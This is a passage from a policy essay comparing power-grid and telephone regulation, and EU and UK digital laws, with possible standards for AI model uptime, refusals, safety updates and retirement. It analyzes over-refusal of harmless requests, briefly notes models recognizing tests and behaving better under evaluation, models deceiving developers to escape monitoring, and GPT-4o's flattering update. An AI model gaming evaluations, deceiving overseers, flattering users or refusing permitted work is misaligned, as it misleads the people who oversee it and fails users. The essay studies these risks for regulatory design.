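NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that transmission outages have become shorter and less severe, and that companies restore power faster. This is encouraging, but NERC is partly assessing its own work, and better equipment could also explain the trend. The standards applied across the US mainland at once, so we can't compare it with a similar region that lacked them.

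Huntoon, an energy lawyer, argues that the standards have had "little measurable impact on reliability" and that they could prevent relatively few outages. NERC's early enforcement record gives some support to the complaint that it spent effort on the wrong things. By the end of 2012 it had confirmed 5,115 violations, but it later judged that only 1.6%, about 80, had a serious impact on reliability. NERC has since focused more on the riskiest violations.

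The absence of major blackouts in the first three years was weak evidence that the standards worked, though supporters cited it early on. McAllister and Dawson (2010), in *Restoring Faith in the Bulk-Power System*, pointed out that nothing like the blackouts of 1965, 1977 and 2003 had happened while a company was in full compliance. But those blackouts came roughly two decades apart on average, so there was about an 85% chance of getting through three years without one even if the standards did nothing.

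The grid performed reliably in 2025 but with less margin for error, according to NERC's *North American bulk power system performed reliably in 2025*. Robb (2026), testifying to Congress for NERC, described many strong measurements alongside close calls such as Winter Storm Fern. Utility Dive reported that power plants' forced-outage rate rose to 9.2% in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8% in the past, and that coal and gas plants were largely responsible. Standards on matters such as tree trimming can do little to prevent outages at worn-out coal plants.

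The case for mandatory standards is stronger for particular precautions than for overall reliability. Voluntary rules failed in 2003, and many plants remained unprepared for cold weather despite years of warnings. Fines presumably made companies take such precautions more seriously, but nobody has convincingly measured how many outages this prevented. AI regulators could measure the effect of their rules better by collecting a few years of data before the rules took effect.

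### Keeping a model available

A model can be unreliable because people can't reach it or because it doesn't behave as its developer specified. The first problem is much like a power cut. A regulator could measure the share of valid requests answered within a set time and require developers to publish it.

In December 2024, new monitoring software overloaded the systems that manage OpenAI's servers, and ChatGPT was down for more than four hours. In June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of the company's servers off from its network, and users had trouble for much of a day. A standard requiring a model to be available 99.9% of the time would allow just under nine hours of outages a year, and the December outage alone would have used up about half of that.

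The recorded length of an outage would depend on how the regulator measures it. If a third of requests fail for ten hours, a regulator that counts time might record a ten-hour outage, while one that counts failed requests would record the equivalent of about three hours and twenty minutes. The regulator would also need a rule for deliberate withdrawals. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to obey a government order, and it would be unfair to fine a company for doing that.

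Grid practices transfer fairly well to keeping an AI model available. A developer could keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of its largest data center, and it could test each update on a few servers before installing it on the rest. Limiting capacity shortages to one day in ten years would cost more, because the developer would have to keep expensive chips idle for rare surges in demand. That expense may be worthwhile for a developer that supplies hospitals but not for one that offers an app for casual use.

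The N-1 rule works less well across companies. When one power plant fails, another can supply identical electricity, but a business customer that keeps a second developer's model as a backup has to test both because they may behave differently. Rules on digital resilience in Europe and Britain also deal with dependence on a single supplier.

Availability figures also miss refusals. A model that instantly declined every request would have perfect uptime.

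### Behaving as specified

A standard for behavior would have to measure how often a model does what its behavioral specification requires. It would have to count at least two kinds of error: giving harmful answers and refusing harmless requests. Studies of over-refusal count the second kind, but a model that rarely refuses harmless requests may still give harmful answers.

Power outages can be measured in megawatt-hours lost, though the same loss may do more damage in one place than another, but a model's errors have no common unit. Instructions for making a nerve agent can do much more harm than instructions for picking a lock, and refusing to discuss a drug overdose can do much more damage than refusing to write a rude limerick. A regulator would have to weight each kind of error, and people would disagree about the weights partly for moral reasons.

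Measuring how often a model gives harmful answers is difficult. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of hazardous requests, and the grading software mistakenly flags 0.1% of the safe answers as harmful. About half of the flagged answers will be false alarms. People can check the flagged answers, but they also need to look for harmful answers the software missed, and they may need expert training to recognize a working recipe for a virus.

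Some users also try to make the model fail by rewording their requests. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, someone who automated 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So a tiny average failure rate could offer little protection against a determined attacker. The grid's cybersecurity standards deal with attackers largely by requiring precautions, without setting a permitted rate of successful attacks.

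A regulator could apply the N-1 rule by requiring a developer to test whether its model still refuses the most dangerous requests with a filter switched off, and whether the filter still blocks harmful answers if the model's trained refusals fail. If each layer misses 1% of attacks and the failures are unrelated, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. But the same disguised wording may fool both layers, much as one heat wave can overload two power lines, and the combined failure rate could then be close to 1%. Developers would need to test for these shared weaknesses.

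Updates to a model can have side effects that are hard to predict. Grid engineers can use physical laws to estimate how current will flow after a line fails, but developers have no comparable theory of how extra training on one subject will change a model's answers on another. This is how OpenAI ended up with an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o. CIP-010 requires companies to check which controls a change could affect, but a change to a model's parameters may affect any of them.

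Unlike a generator, a model can also sometimes recognize from an artificial-looking scenario that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it would with a real user. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this, but a model may learn it in training without anyone intending it. A regulator would therefore need evidence from real use as well as tests, and collecting it would mean reading some users' conversations.

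### One update and three possible standards

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A model receives a billion requests a day, of which a million are hazardous and the rest are harmless. A safety update would cut harmful answers from 0.10% to 0.02% of the hazardous requests, but raise over-refusal from 0.5% to 0.8% of the harmless ones.

| | Before the update | After the update |
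|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers per day | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmless requests refused per day | about 5 million | about 8 million |
| All requests handled correctly | 99.50% | 99.20% |

The update prevents 800 harmful answers a day but adds about 3 million unnecessary refusals, or roughly 3,700 for each harmful answer prevented. If the developer had to wait 35 days, the model would give 28,000 harmful answers that the update would have prevented, but users would avoid about 105 million unnecessary refusals.

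Under a standard for overall accuracy, this safety update would count as a step backwards, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. If the required accuracy were 99.3%, the update would put the developer in violation. But if a standard limited only harmful answers, a developer could meet it by refusing everything.

The regulator could instead limit both rates. Suppose it allowed harmful answers to 0.05% of hazardous requests and refusals of 0.6% of harmless ones. The old version would fail the first limit and the new version would fail the second, so the developer would break the rules whichever it chose. It would have a good reason to build a better filter, but it would still need to know which version to run in the meantime.

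Whether the update is worthwhile depends on how the errors affect people. If each refusal wastes 30 seconds while the user rewords the question, 3 million refusals a day waste 25,000 hours. That is a lot of time, but it would be acceptable if the update prevents mass poisonings. If only one harmful answer in a thousand would have led to serious harm, waiting 35 days would allow 28 such cases. If nearly all the harmful answers gave information anyone could find in a library, the update might do more harm than good.

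Averages can also hide which users are most affected, as with the health agency's refusals under the federal clause. If the 3 million refusals included most of the questions from toxicology laboratories, the model would have become useless to them even though its overall over-refusal rate stayed below 1%.

A sensible standard would cap the rate of seriously harmful answers, with separate caps for a short list of dangers such as biological weapons. It would require the developer to measure over-refusal and publish the figures by subject, but wouldn't cap it at first. This would give more weight to harms that are hard to reverse, while letting customers and the regulator see when a developer was reducing harmful answers by carelessly refusing harmless requests. A developer could make the measurements fairly quickly, though grading the answers accurately would take more work. To have a good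 chance of detecting the changes in this example, it would need about 15,000 hazardous test requests and 11,000 harmless ones for each version.

The standard should also keep the grid's 35-day limits as maximum delays rather than turn them into a waiting period. The developer could then have released the update on the day it was ready.

### The incident and audit laws that states already have

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, mainly to prevent catastrophes. None of these laws limits how often a model may give harmful answers or refuse reasonable requests.

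California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and lets the state seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company doesn't follow its own framework. Like a utility with a published tariff, the company must keep to what it has published, but no regulator has to approve the framework first. NERC's standards are stricter in this respect, because FERC can reject a standard the industry wrote for itself.

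SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include cases outside a test where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under the law, "catastrophic" generally refers to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers would not normally have to report the 1,000 harmful answers a day in the example.

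New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Grid companies must report a successful cyberattack on their important control systems within an hour of confirming it. An hour would be too short for many AI incidents, because it can take days to find out whether a model caused the harm. But a developer could send a brief warning early and explain the cause later.

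Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. An annual audit can check whether a company keeps proper records, tests its models and follows its own procedures. It will be less useful for checking a particular update, because a developer may replace its model several times between audits. The model may also recognize an auditor's tests and behave differently during them.

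Under a useful rule in the California law, a developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model before or when releasing it. The developer can therefore release a major safety update as soon as the report is ready. The law does not specify how much over-refusal would count as a substantial modification, and many filter changes presumably would not qualify.

### An emergency route for safety updates

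If a future law required testing or notice before an update, it would need an exception for urgent dangers. Suppose a developer learns on a Friday evening that a new phrasing gets its model to explain how to produce a toxin. The developer should be able to block those answers that night.

FERC has dealt with a similar problem in the grid's cybersecurity standards. Some equipment can't perform a required security function, and companies used to need approval for each exception. NERC proposed letting companies decide for themselves when they needed an exception. FERC (2026) agreed to drop prior approval but worried that nobody would know how often companies used exceptions. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria and to require companies to report each exception and protect the equipment in some other way. NERC must also send FERC anonymized totals every year.

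An AI version of grid reliability standards could let a developer change a model immediately if it had specific evidence that waiting would probably cause serious harm. A named senior employee would record the evidence, the change and any less restrictive option the developer had rejected. Within 24 hours, the developer would notify the regulator and tell affected customers that the model might refuse more requests in a certain field. The customer notice would leave out details that could help someone get around the fix.

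Within a week, the developer would have to measure harmful answers and over-refusals under the new version. In the example, releasing the update immediately would add about 3 million refusals a day. If the developer narrowed the filter at the end of that week and brought over-refusal back to 0.5%, the update would have caused about 21 million extra refusals, compared with 105 million if the rough version stayed in place for 35 days.

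After 35 days, the update would have to go through the ordinary tests. The emergency authority would then end, but the filter shouldn't switch off automatically, because this could bring back the original danger. If the tests showed too much over-refusal, the regulator could order the developer to narrow the filter, but only with evidence that the narrower version was safe. A customer such as a poison-control center could ask for an exception at any time. The developer should also keep the old version in case the fix proved worse than the flaw.

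Some developers would be tempted to call every update an emergency. FERC faced a similar problem when power-plant owners wanted to declare for themselves that they couldn't install freeze protection. It accepted that some exemptions were reasonable but required objective criteria and someone to review the exemptions. For AI, the regulator could publish how often each developer used the emergency route and fine those that invented emergencies. It should not punish honest mistakes, because developers would then hesitate to act in real emergencies.

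The route would also need to cover some updates that loosen a model's restrictions. During a disease outbreak, a filter might stop doctors from getting urgent advice about the infection. The developer could reasonably switch the filter off at once for verified hospitals, but switching it off for everybody could help someone spread the disease, so a general loosening should go through the ordinary tests.

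## European and British rules for critical and dominant digital services

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine," which gives OpenAI duties that most of its competitors don't have. Under much of the EU's and Britain's digital law, an authority designates a company or one of its services, usually because it meets criteria in a statute, and the company then has extra duties. The Commission mainly had to check how many people used ChatGPT, whereas the Ohio judges had to work out whether Google resembled a carrier.

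Some of these laws are meant to keep important services running and do little to control what a model answers. The EU's laws on large platforms and on AI do more to control those answers.

### Technology suppliers to banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must manage their technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and control their dependence on suppliers. DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly.

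ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities chose the first critical providers. They collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then judged how important each supplier was to the financial system and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could object before the decision became final. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), the authorities named 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google trains the Gemini models, so the list includes an AI developer, though presumably because of its cloud business.

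At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but they gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The companies may hope that one official inspection will reassure hundreds of banks that would otherwise each send their own questions. It could save them little work, because EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, stresses that the oversight does not replace financial firms' own responsibilities.

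The registers may also understate how much banks depend on a developer. A bank can use Claude through Amazon's cloud, or inside another company's software, without signing a contract with Anthropic. Business Quarter notes that financial firms have to consider these indirect dependencies too.

A designated supplier gets a lead overseer. Under the law, reproduced in *Article 33, Tasks Of The Lead Overseer, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, the overseer assesses the "security, availability, continuity, scalability and quality" of the supplier's services. It also looks at testing, audits, prompt incident reports to customers, and whether departing customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, according to Advisera's *Article 33*.

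The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and ask what the supplier has done about its recommendations. But a supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. DORA's fines on suppliers are for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, and they cannot exceed 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A developer with $25 billion in yearly sales would risk about $685,000 a day. It would probably worry more about national authorities' power, as a last resort, to make banks suspend their use of a supplier.

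Banks' own duties also affect their suppliers. A bank must test and approve changes to its systems and have an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical function. It must send its first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it.

Britain has similar rules for "critical third parties" that supply the financial sector. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them under rules that took effect in January 2025. A designated supplier must manage changes to its service systematically, regularly test whether it could cope with severe disruption, report incidents in stages, and prepare for an orderly end to the service. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.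 In January 2026 the British regulators signed an agreement with their EU counterparts to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers much more of the economy, including energy, hospitals, cloud services and data centers. It mostly applies automatically to companies above a certain size in listed sectors. They must take precautions against attacks and breakdowns, give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and file a fuller report within 72 hours. AI models are not a listed sector, but online search engines are, so NIS2 might cover ChatGPT's search function, though this is an inference. Even then, it would not affect which questions ChatGPT should answer.

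### When a refusal interrupts a bank's work

Suppose a bank's security team uses a model through an API to analyze malicious software. The model's developer then installs a stricter filter, and the model starts refusing 30% of the team's requests, even though the developer's servers are working normally.

DORA would probably not treat this as an incident, because it defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems, and the filter is working as the developer intended. The bank also couldn't complain that the refusal policy was too strict, because DORA doesn't entitle a bank to an answer, or even to an account.

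The bank might have a better case under its contract. DORA requires contracts with technology suppliers to describe the level of service. The refusals would break a promise by the developer that the model will complete 95% of malware requests, but not a promise only that it will be available 99.9% of the time. A bank with enough bargaining power could use resilience law to limit refusals, though a small one would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

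If the developer were designated, the overseer could also cite its interest in the "quality" of the service to recommend that the developer give banks notice of stricter filters, or let them keep the old version while they test the new one. The British rule on managing changes could support a similar demand. Resilience law could therefore influence how quickly the developer changes its refusal policy and behavioral specification, although it leaves their content to the developer.

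Financial regulators also have reasons to want fast updates. In 2026 the three EU authorities issued a joint statement on the cyber risks of advanced AI models, calling for stronger governance and resilience (Cyprus Mail, *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector*, 2026). These measures would protect banks from attackers who use such models, but would not by themselves make the models refuse to help attackers. In December, Clancy reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies (*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, 2026).

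Fast patching and careful testing conflict more for AI models than for most software, because a safety update can also change a model's answers to legitimate questions. Letting banks keep the old version for a few weeks would help, unless the update was meant to fix a flaw in that version.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to designated services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). ChatGPT joined Google Search and Microsoft's Bing as designated search engines.

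By January 2027, OpenAI must begin assessing and reducing the "systemic risks" of ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists these as risks related to illegal content, children, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows.

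It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because many conversations never involve a web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They think the chat function might count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Retraining the model to handle search questions differently would probably also change the answers it gives without a search, but OpenAI could avoid this by filtering only searches.

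In *EU Big Tech Laws*, the law professor de Streel (2026) insists that the DSA is "not a content law," because it leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. It could still considerably affect what AI models refuse to do. If ChatGPT gave teenagers advice on starving themselves, OpenAI would have to address this, and training the model to decline would be an obvious step. OpenAI would take the Commission's complaints seriously because the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion on yearly sales of $25 billion.

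The DSA could also discourage some refusals. The fundamental rights it protects include the freedom to receive information, so a model that declined every question about abortion law might create a systemic risk. This is an inference about how the Commission might use the law. A company would probably still fear complaints about harmful answers more than complaints about refusals, because a harmful answer to a child brings much worse publicity than an unhelpful one.

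OpenAI still writes its own Model Spec, but the Commission can find that the Spec's rules don't reduce risks enough. The DSA requires a company to do a new risk assessment before it introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The company does the assessment itself and doesn't have to wait for approval, so it could still release an urgent safety update quickly.

Approved researchers can also request data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. Researchers might also use it to measure how often ChatGPT refuses users' real questions about health or elections, which a test with invented prompts can't establish.

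Other assistants come under the DSA when they are part of a designated service. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) explain in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* that a very large platform or search engine must meet its DSA obligations for the language models it builds in. This should cover AI Overviews in Google Search and Grok's replies on X. The Commission did not name Claude or the separate Gemini app when it designated ChatGPT.

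### Could ChatGPT become a gatekeeper?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers," companies that businesses have to go through to reach their customers, in order to make digital markets more competitive. It covers only ten kinds of service, such as app stores, search engines and operating systems. By de Streel's count, the European Commission has designated seven companies as gatekeepers for 23 services.

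Generative AI is not one of the ten kinds of service the DMA covers, but search engines are, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA matters here too. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that making OpenAI a gatekeeper "no longer looks far-fetched." The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion (or has EU sales of €7.5 billion) and its service has had more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. OpenAI did not open web search to ChatGPT's free users until December 2024, so the presumption is unlikely to apply before 2028.

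The Commission could act sooner. It designated Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few users to meet the thresholds, because those users were locked in. A service can also meet the thresholds and avoid designation, as Bing did when Microsoft persuaded the Commission that it was not an important gateway. The DMA also covers virtual assistants, and a chatbot that books restaurants and sends emails might fit that category, but none of the 23 designated services is a virtual assistant.

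Britain has its own law for dominant digital companies. In October 2025 its competition authority designated Google's search business, including AI Overviews, but left out the Gemini assistant for now.

If the EU designated OpenAI a gatekeeper for ChatGPT under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), OpenAI could not rank its own services above competitors' in ChatGPT's search results. When a user asked for a hotel, ChatGPT couldn't put an OpenAI booking service first just because OpenAI owned it. OpenAI would also need users' consent before combining their personal data across its services, which could limit the data available for training. But the DMA would not require ChatGPT to answer any particular question, and OpenAI could still write its own refusal policy and update its models without permission.

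### How close these laws come to utility regulation

De Streel argues that the DMA and the DSA together may be an emerging form of utility regulation, although neither mentions public utilities. He divides utility law into rules on market structure, nondiscriminatory access, universal service and protection from risks. The DMA covers much of nondiscriminatory access, and the DSA much of protection from risks.

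His argument depends on a change in utility law since the late 1970s. Regulators used to accept telephone companies as monopolies and protect their customers, mainly by controlling prices. Later they tried to open the parts of the network that competitors needed, so that customers could choose. The DMA follows the later approach. For example, it makes Apple and Google allow other companies' app stores on their phones.

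Common carriers could always exclude people who would harm others, and De Streel sees the DSA as writing that exception into law and regulating how platforms use it. For AI, this suggests a middle course between a duty to answer and complete freedom to refuse. A developer could keep its refusal policy but would have to show a regulator that it had considered the risks of both refusing and answering.

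He finds several gaps. The EU can break up a gatekeeper only after systematic violations, meaning at least three in eight years. The DMA allows the Commission to designate cloud services, but it had designated none when he wrote. It opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in November 2025. EU law also does not clearly require companies to offer everyone a basic version of a service. The nearest equivalents are rules that let people use large platforms with less personalization. He adds that the DSA does not prohibit the personalized advertising that may give platforms a reason to spread harmful content.

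De Streel cites another law professor, Christopher Yoo, who argues that duties to carry have worked well when products are interchangeable, connections are simple, the technology is stable, the network is already built, and demand and market shares are steady. AI models meet perhaps one of these conditions, simple connections. This is a strong objection to detailed rules about how a model should perform, but a weaker objection to requiring that similar customers get the same model at the same price.

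European competition law already has something like a duty to serve. Google refused to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car dashboards. In 2025 the EU's top court held in that case that a dominant company that builds a platform for others to use may have to let a competitor connect, unless this is technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Anthropic built its API for outside customers, so a European company in Windsurf's position could cite this ruling. But it would have to prove that Anthropic was dominant, which would be difficult while Anthropic had less than half the market.

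### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with dangerous behavior more directly. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models, roughly what the literature calls foundation models, apply to those with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate others. As Kuenzler and Schmid explain, the developer must evaluate the model, have testers try to make it misbehave, assess its systemic risks and report serious incidents. It must also reduce those risks and protect the model from theft and tampering.

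If testing shows that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, the Act requires the developer to reduce that risk, though it doesn't list the requests a model must decline. The obvious methods are trained refusals, filters and limits on who gets access. The systemic-risk duties don't also require developers to measure over-refusal, so they push developers toward caution more consistently than the DSA does.

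In 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. The code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, covers behavioral specifications. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. This resembles filing a tariff, except that the developer doesn't have to publish the full report or wait for the office to approve it. The developer must keep assessing the model after release, but it can make safety updates immediately.

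Kuenzler and Schmid object that the AI Act and the DSA both treat political slant in models as a side issue. They warn that extra training meant to prevent harmful content can accidentally introduce more bias. The training a developer uses to reduce a biological risk, as the Act requires, could also make its model less willing to discuss one side of a political dispute.

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine for developers of these models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum that Kuenzler and Schmid mention is for practices the Act bans. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Digital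 Omnibus has changed some of the Act's deadlines. The Commission's original proposal mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

Morrison Foerster also describes a proposed EU KIDS Act, which would apply age restrictions and safety-by-design requirements to AI chatbots, among other services. The act could affect refusals more than any of the resilience laws, because a developer might have to decide what its model may discuss with a 12-year-old.

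Under the AI Act, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A utility regulator's job is more often to stop a company from withdrawing a service that people still depend on.

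## The retirement of GPT-4o and the rule against withdrawing service without permission

OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days because users protested, and removed it for good in early 2026. A telephone company would have needed the FCC's permission to withdraw a service like this. GPT-4o is a hard case for such a rule because the warm, flattering manner that made people want to keep the model also led to lawsuits.

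### From a flattering update to the final retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and changed it repeatedly under the same name. An update that finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, made the model praise bad ideas and encourage people's doubts and anger. OpenAI later explained that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training that had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and a small trial with users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It began restoring the previous version on April 28.

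On August 7, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. Some were partway through creative projects, and others had become attached to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI soon restored it for paying users, and Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

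Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In November, plaintiffs in California filed seven more lawsuits, four of them over suicides, accusing the company of releasing GPT-4o too quickly despite warnings that it was dangerously flattering. OpenAI had meanwhile begun sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to a newer model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o, and many users objected to that too.

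On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and help with creative work its fans had asked for. OpenAI gave no safety reason and did not mention the lawsuits, although a company facing such claims has an obvious motive to stop offering the model.

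The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users, about 900,000 people were choosing GPT-4o each day, or fewer if the percentage covered only that day's users. Only paying users could choose the model after OpenAI restored it, so if one user in twenty paid, about 2% of those with access were choosing it. People campaigned to save GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reported that the campaign also raised worries about accessibility.

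OpenAI had said that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT 26 days after GPT-4o, on March 11, so anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 had to switch again.

The amount of notice has varied a lot. OpenAI gave organizations extra time with GPT-4o in custom GPTs, the specialized assistants customers set up inside ChatGPT, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list different notice periods for two later retirements.

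| Withdrawal from ChatGPT | Announced | Took effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most users | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, ordinary chats | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4o, organizations' custom GPTs | January 29, 2026 | April 3, 2026 | 64 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

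OpenAI chose all of these periods itself, and its users had no one to appeal to if they thought a period was too short.

### Permission to stop a telephone service

Section 214 of the Communications Act requires a telephone carrier to get a certificate before it withdraws service. The FCC considers whether the withdrawal would harm the "public convenience and necessity," now or in the future. Under the U.S. Code's *Extension of lines or discontinuance of service*, the FCC can approve just part of the withdrawal or attach conditions. If a carrier goes ahead without permission, a state or "any party in interest" can ask a court to stop it.

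The Code of Federal Regulations' *Discontinuance, reduction, or impairment of service* requires public notice in addition to the carrier's letters to its customers. Customers can then send objections to the FCC. The FCC has normally approved a withdrawal unless customers would be left without the service or a reasonable substitute. In contested cases, it has weighed the cost of continuing the service, the need for it, and the quality and price of the alternatives. Customers are therefore more likely to succeed if they explain what they would no longer be able to do than if they say only that they like the old service.

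These rules became much easier on carriers in March 2026. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) extended automatic approval to every application, so a carrier gets its certificate after 31 days unless the commission intervenes. It also replaced two tests for moving customers off old technology with a single rule. A carrier qualifies for the faster process if it certifies that a suitable replacement service exists, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026).

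The FCC made these changes because old networks are expensive to keep running. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) reports that one company was spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. A developer that must keep an old model available faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it has to reserve computers for the model even when few people use it.

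Carriers also now have blanket permission to "grandfather" old copper services, which means they can stop offering a service to new customers while existing customers keep it (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Adopts Copper Retirement, Call Center Onshoring Orders*, 2026).

### GPT-4o under the telephone test

Section 214 doesn't apply to chatbots, so its effect on GPT-4o's retirement can only be inferred. The result would depend on whether the protected service was ChatGPT or GPT-4o. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI could rely on the exemption for equipment changes and argue that it had only replaced a part with a better one, as a telephone company does when it installs a new switch. But users talk to the model itself, unlike a switch, so those who chose GPT-4o for its manner would have a fair argument that OpenAI had taken away what they were paying for.

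If GPT-4o were the service, the August removal would have been illegal, because OpenAI had no certificate. The 2026 retirement would probably have gone ahead after a short delay. If OpenAI had applied on January 29 and the regulator had published the application that day, automatic approval would have come on March 1, 16 days after the model left ordinary chats. OpenAI could have certified GPT-5.2 as the replacement, since it could do most of the same work and users could set it to a friendlier tone.

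A regulator would have trouble deciding whether GPT-5.2 was an adequate replacement for GPT-4o for users who regarded the older model as a friend. When telephone companies replaced copper lines, the FCC could test, for example, whether medical monitors and burglar alarms would still work. An AI regulator could similarly test whether a new model summarizes documents as accurately as the old one. But no test can show that a new model adequately replaces a particular personality, and a regulator that required an identical personality could never approve the retirement of any model.

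OpenAI could have grandfathered GPT-4o by closing it to new users and letting existing users stay. That would have protected people who had never tried it. But if the model was dangerous mainly to people who had grown dependent on it, those people would still have had access.

Under this procedure, the regulator would also tend to hear only from people who wanted to keep GPT-4o. Hundreds of thousands of users had a reason to write in its defense, but someone it was gradually drawing into a delusion would not have known to complain. The regulator would have to look for evidence of harm itself or require OpenAI to provide it.

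### Filing a change before making it

A tariff restricts changes to a service that the carrier continues to offer. If the FCC hasn't finished its hearing when the 120-day notice period and the five-month suspension end, the change takes effect anyway. For a price increase, the FCC can make the carrier keep records of the extra money it collects and refund it if the increase is found to be unjustified.

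Refunds make it fairly safe to let a disputed price take effect, but they don't work for changes in a model's behavior. If a looser model helps someone make a poison, OpenAI can't undo the help by refunding a $20 subscription. A refund also does little for a scientist who missed a deadline because a stricter model refused to analyze some data. A regulator would therefore have to get more decisions right before a change takes effect, when it has less evidence.

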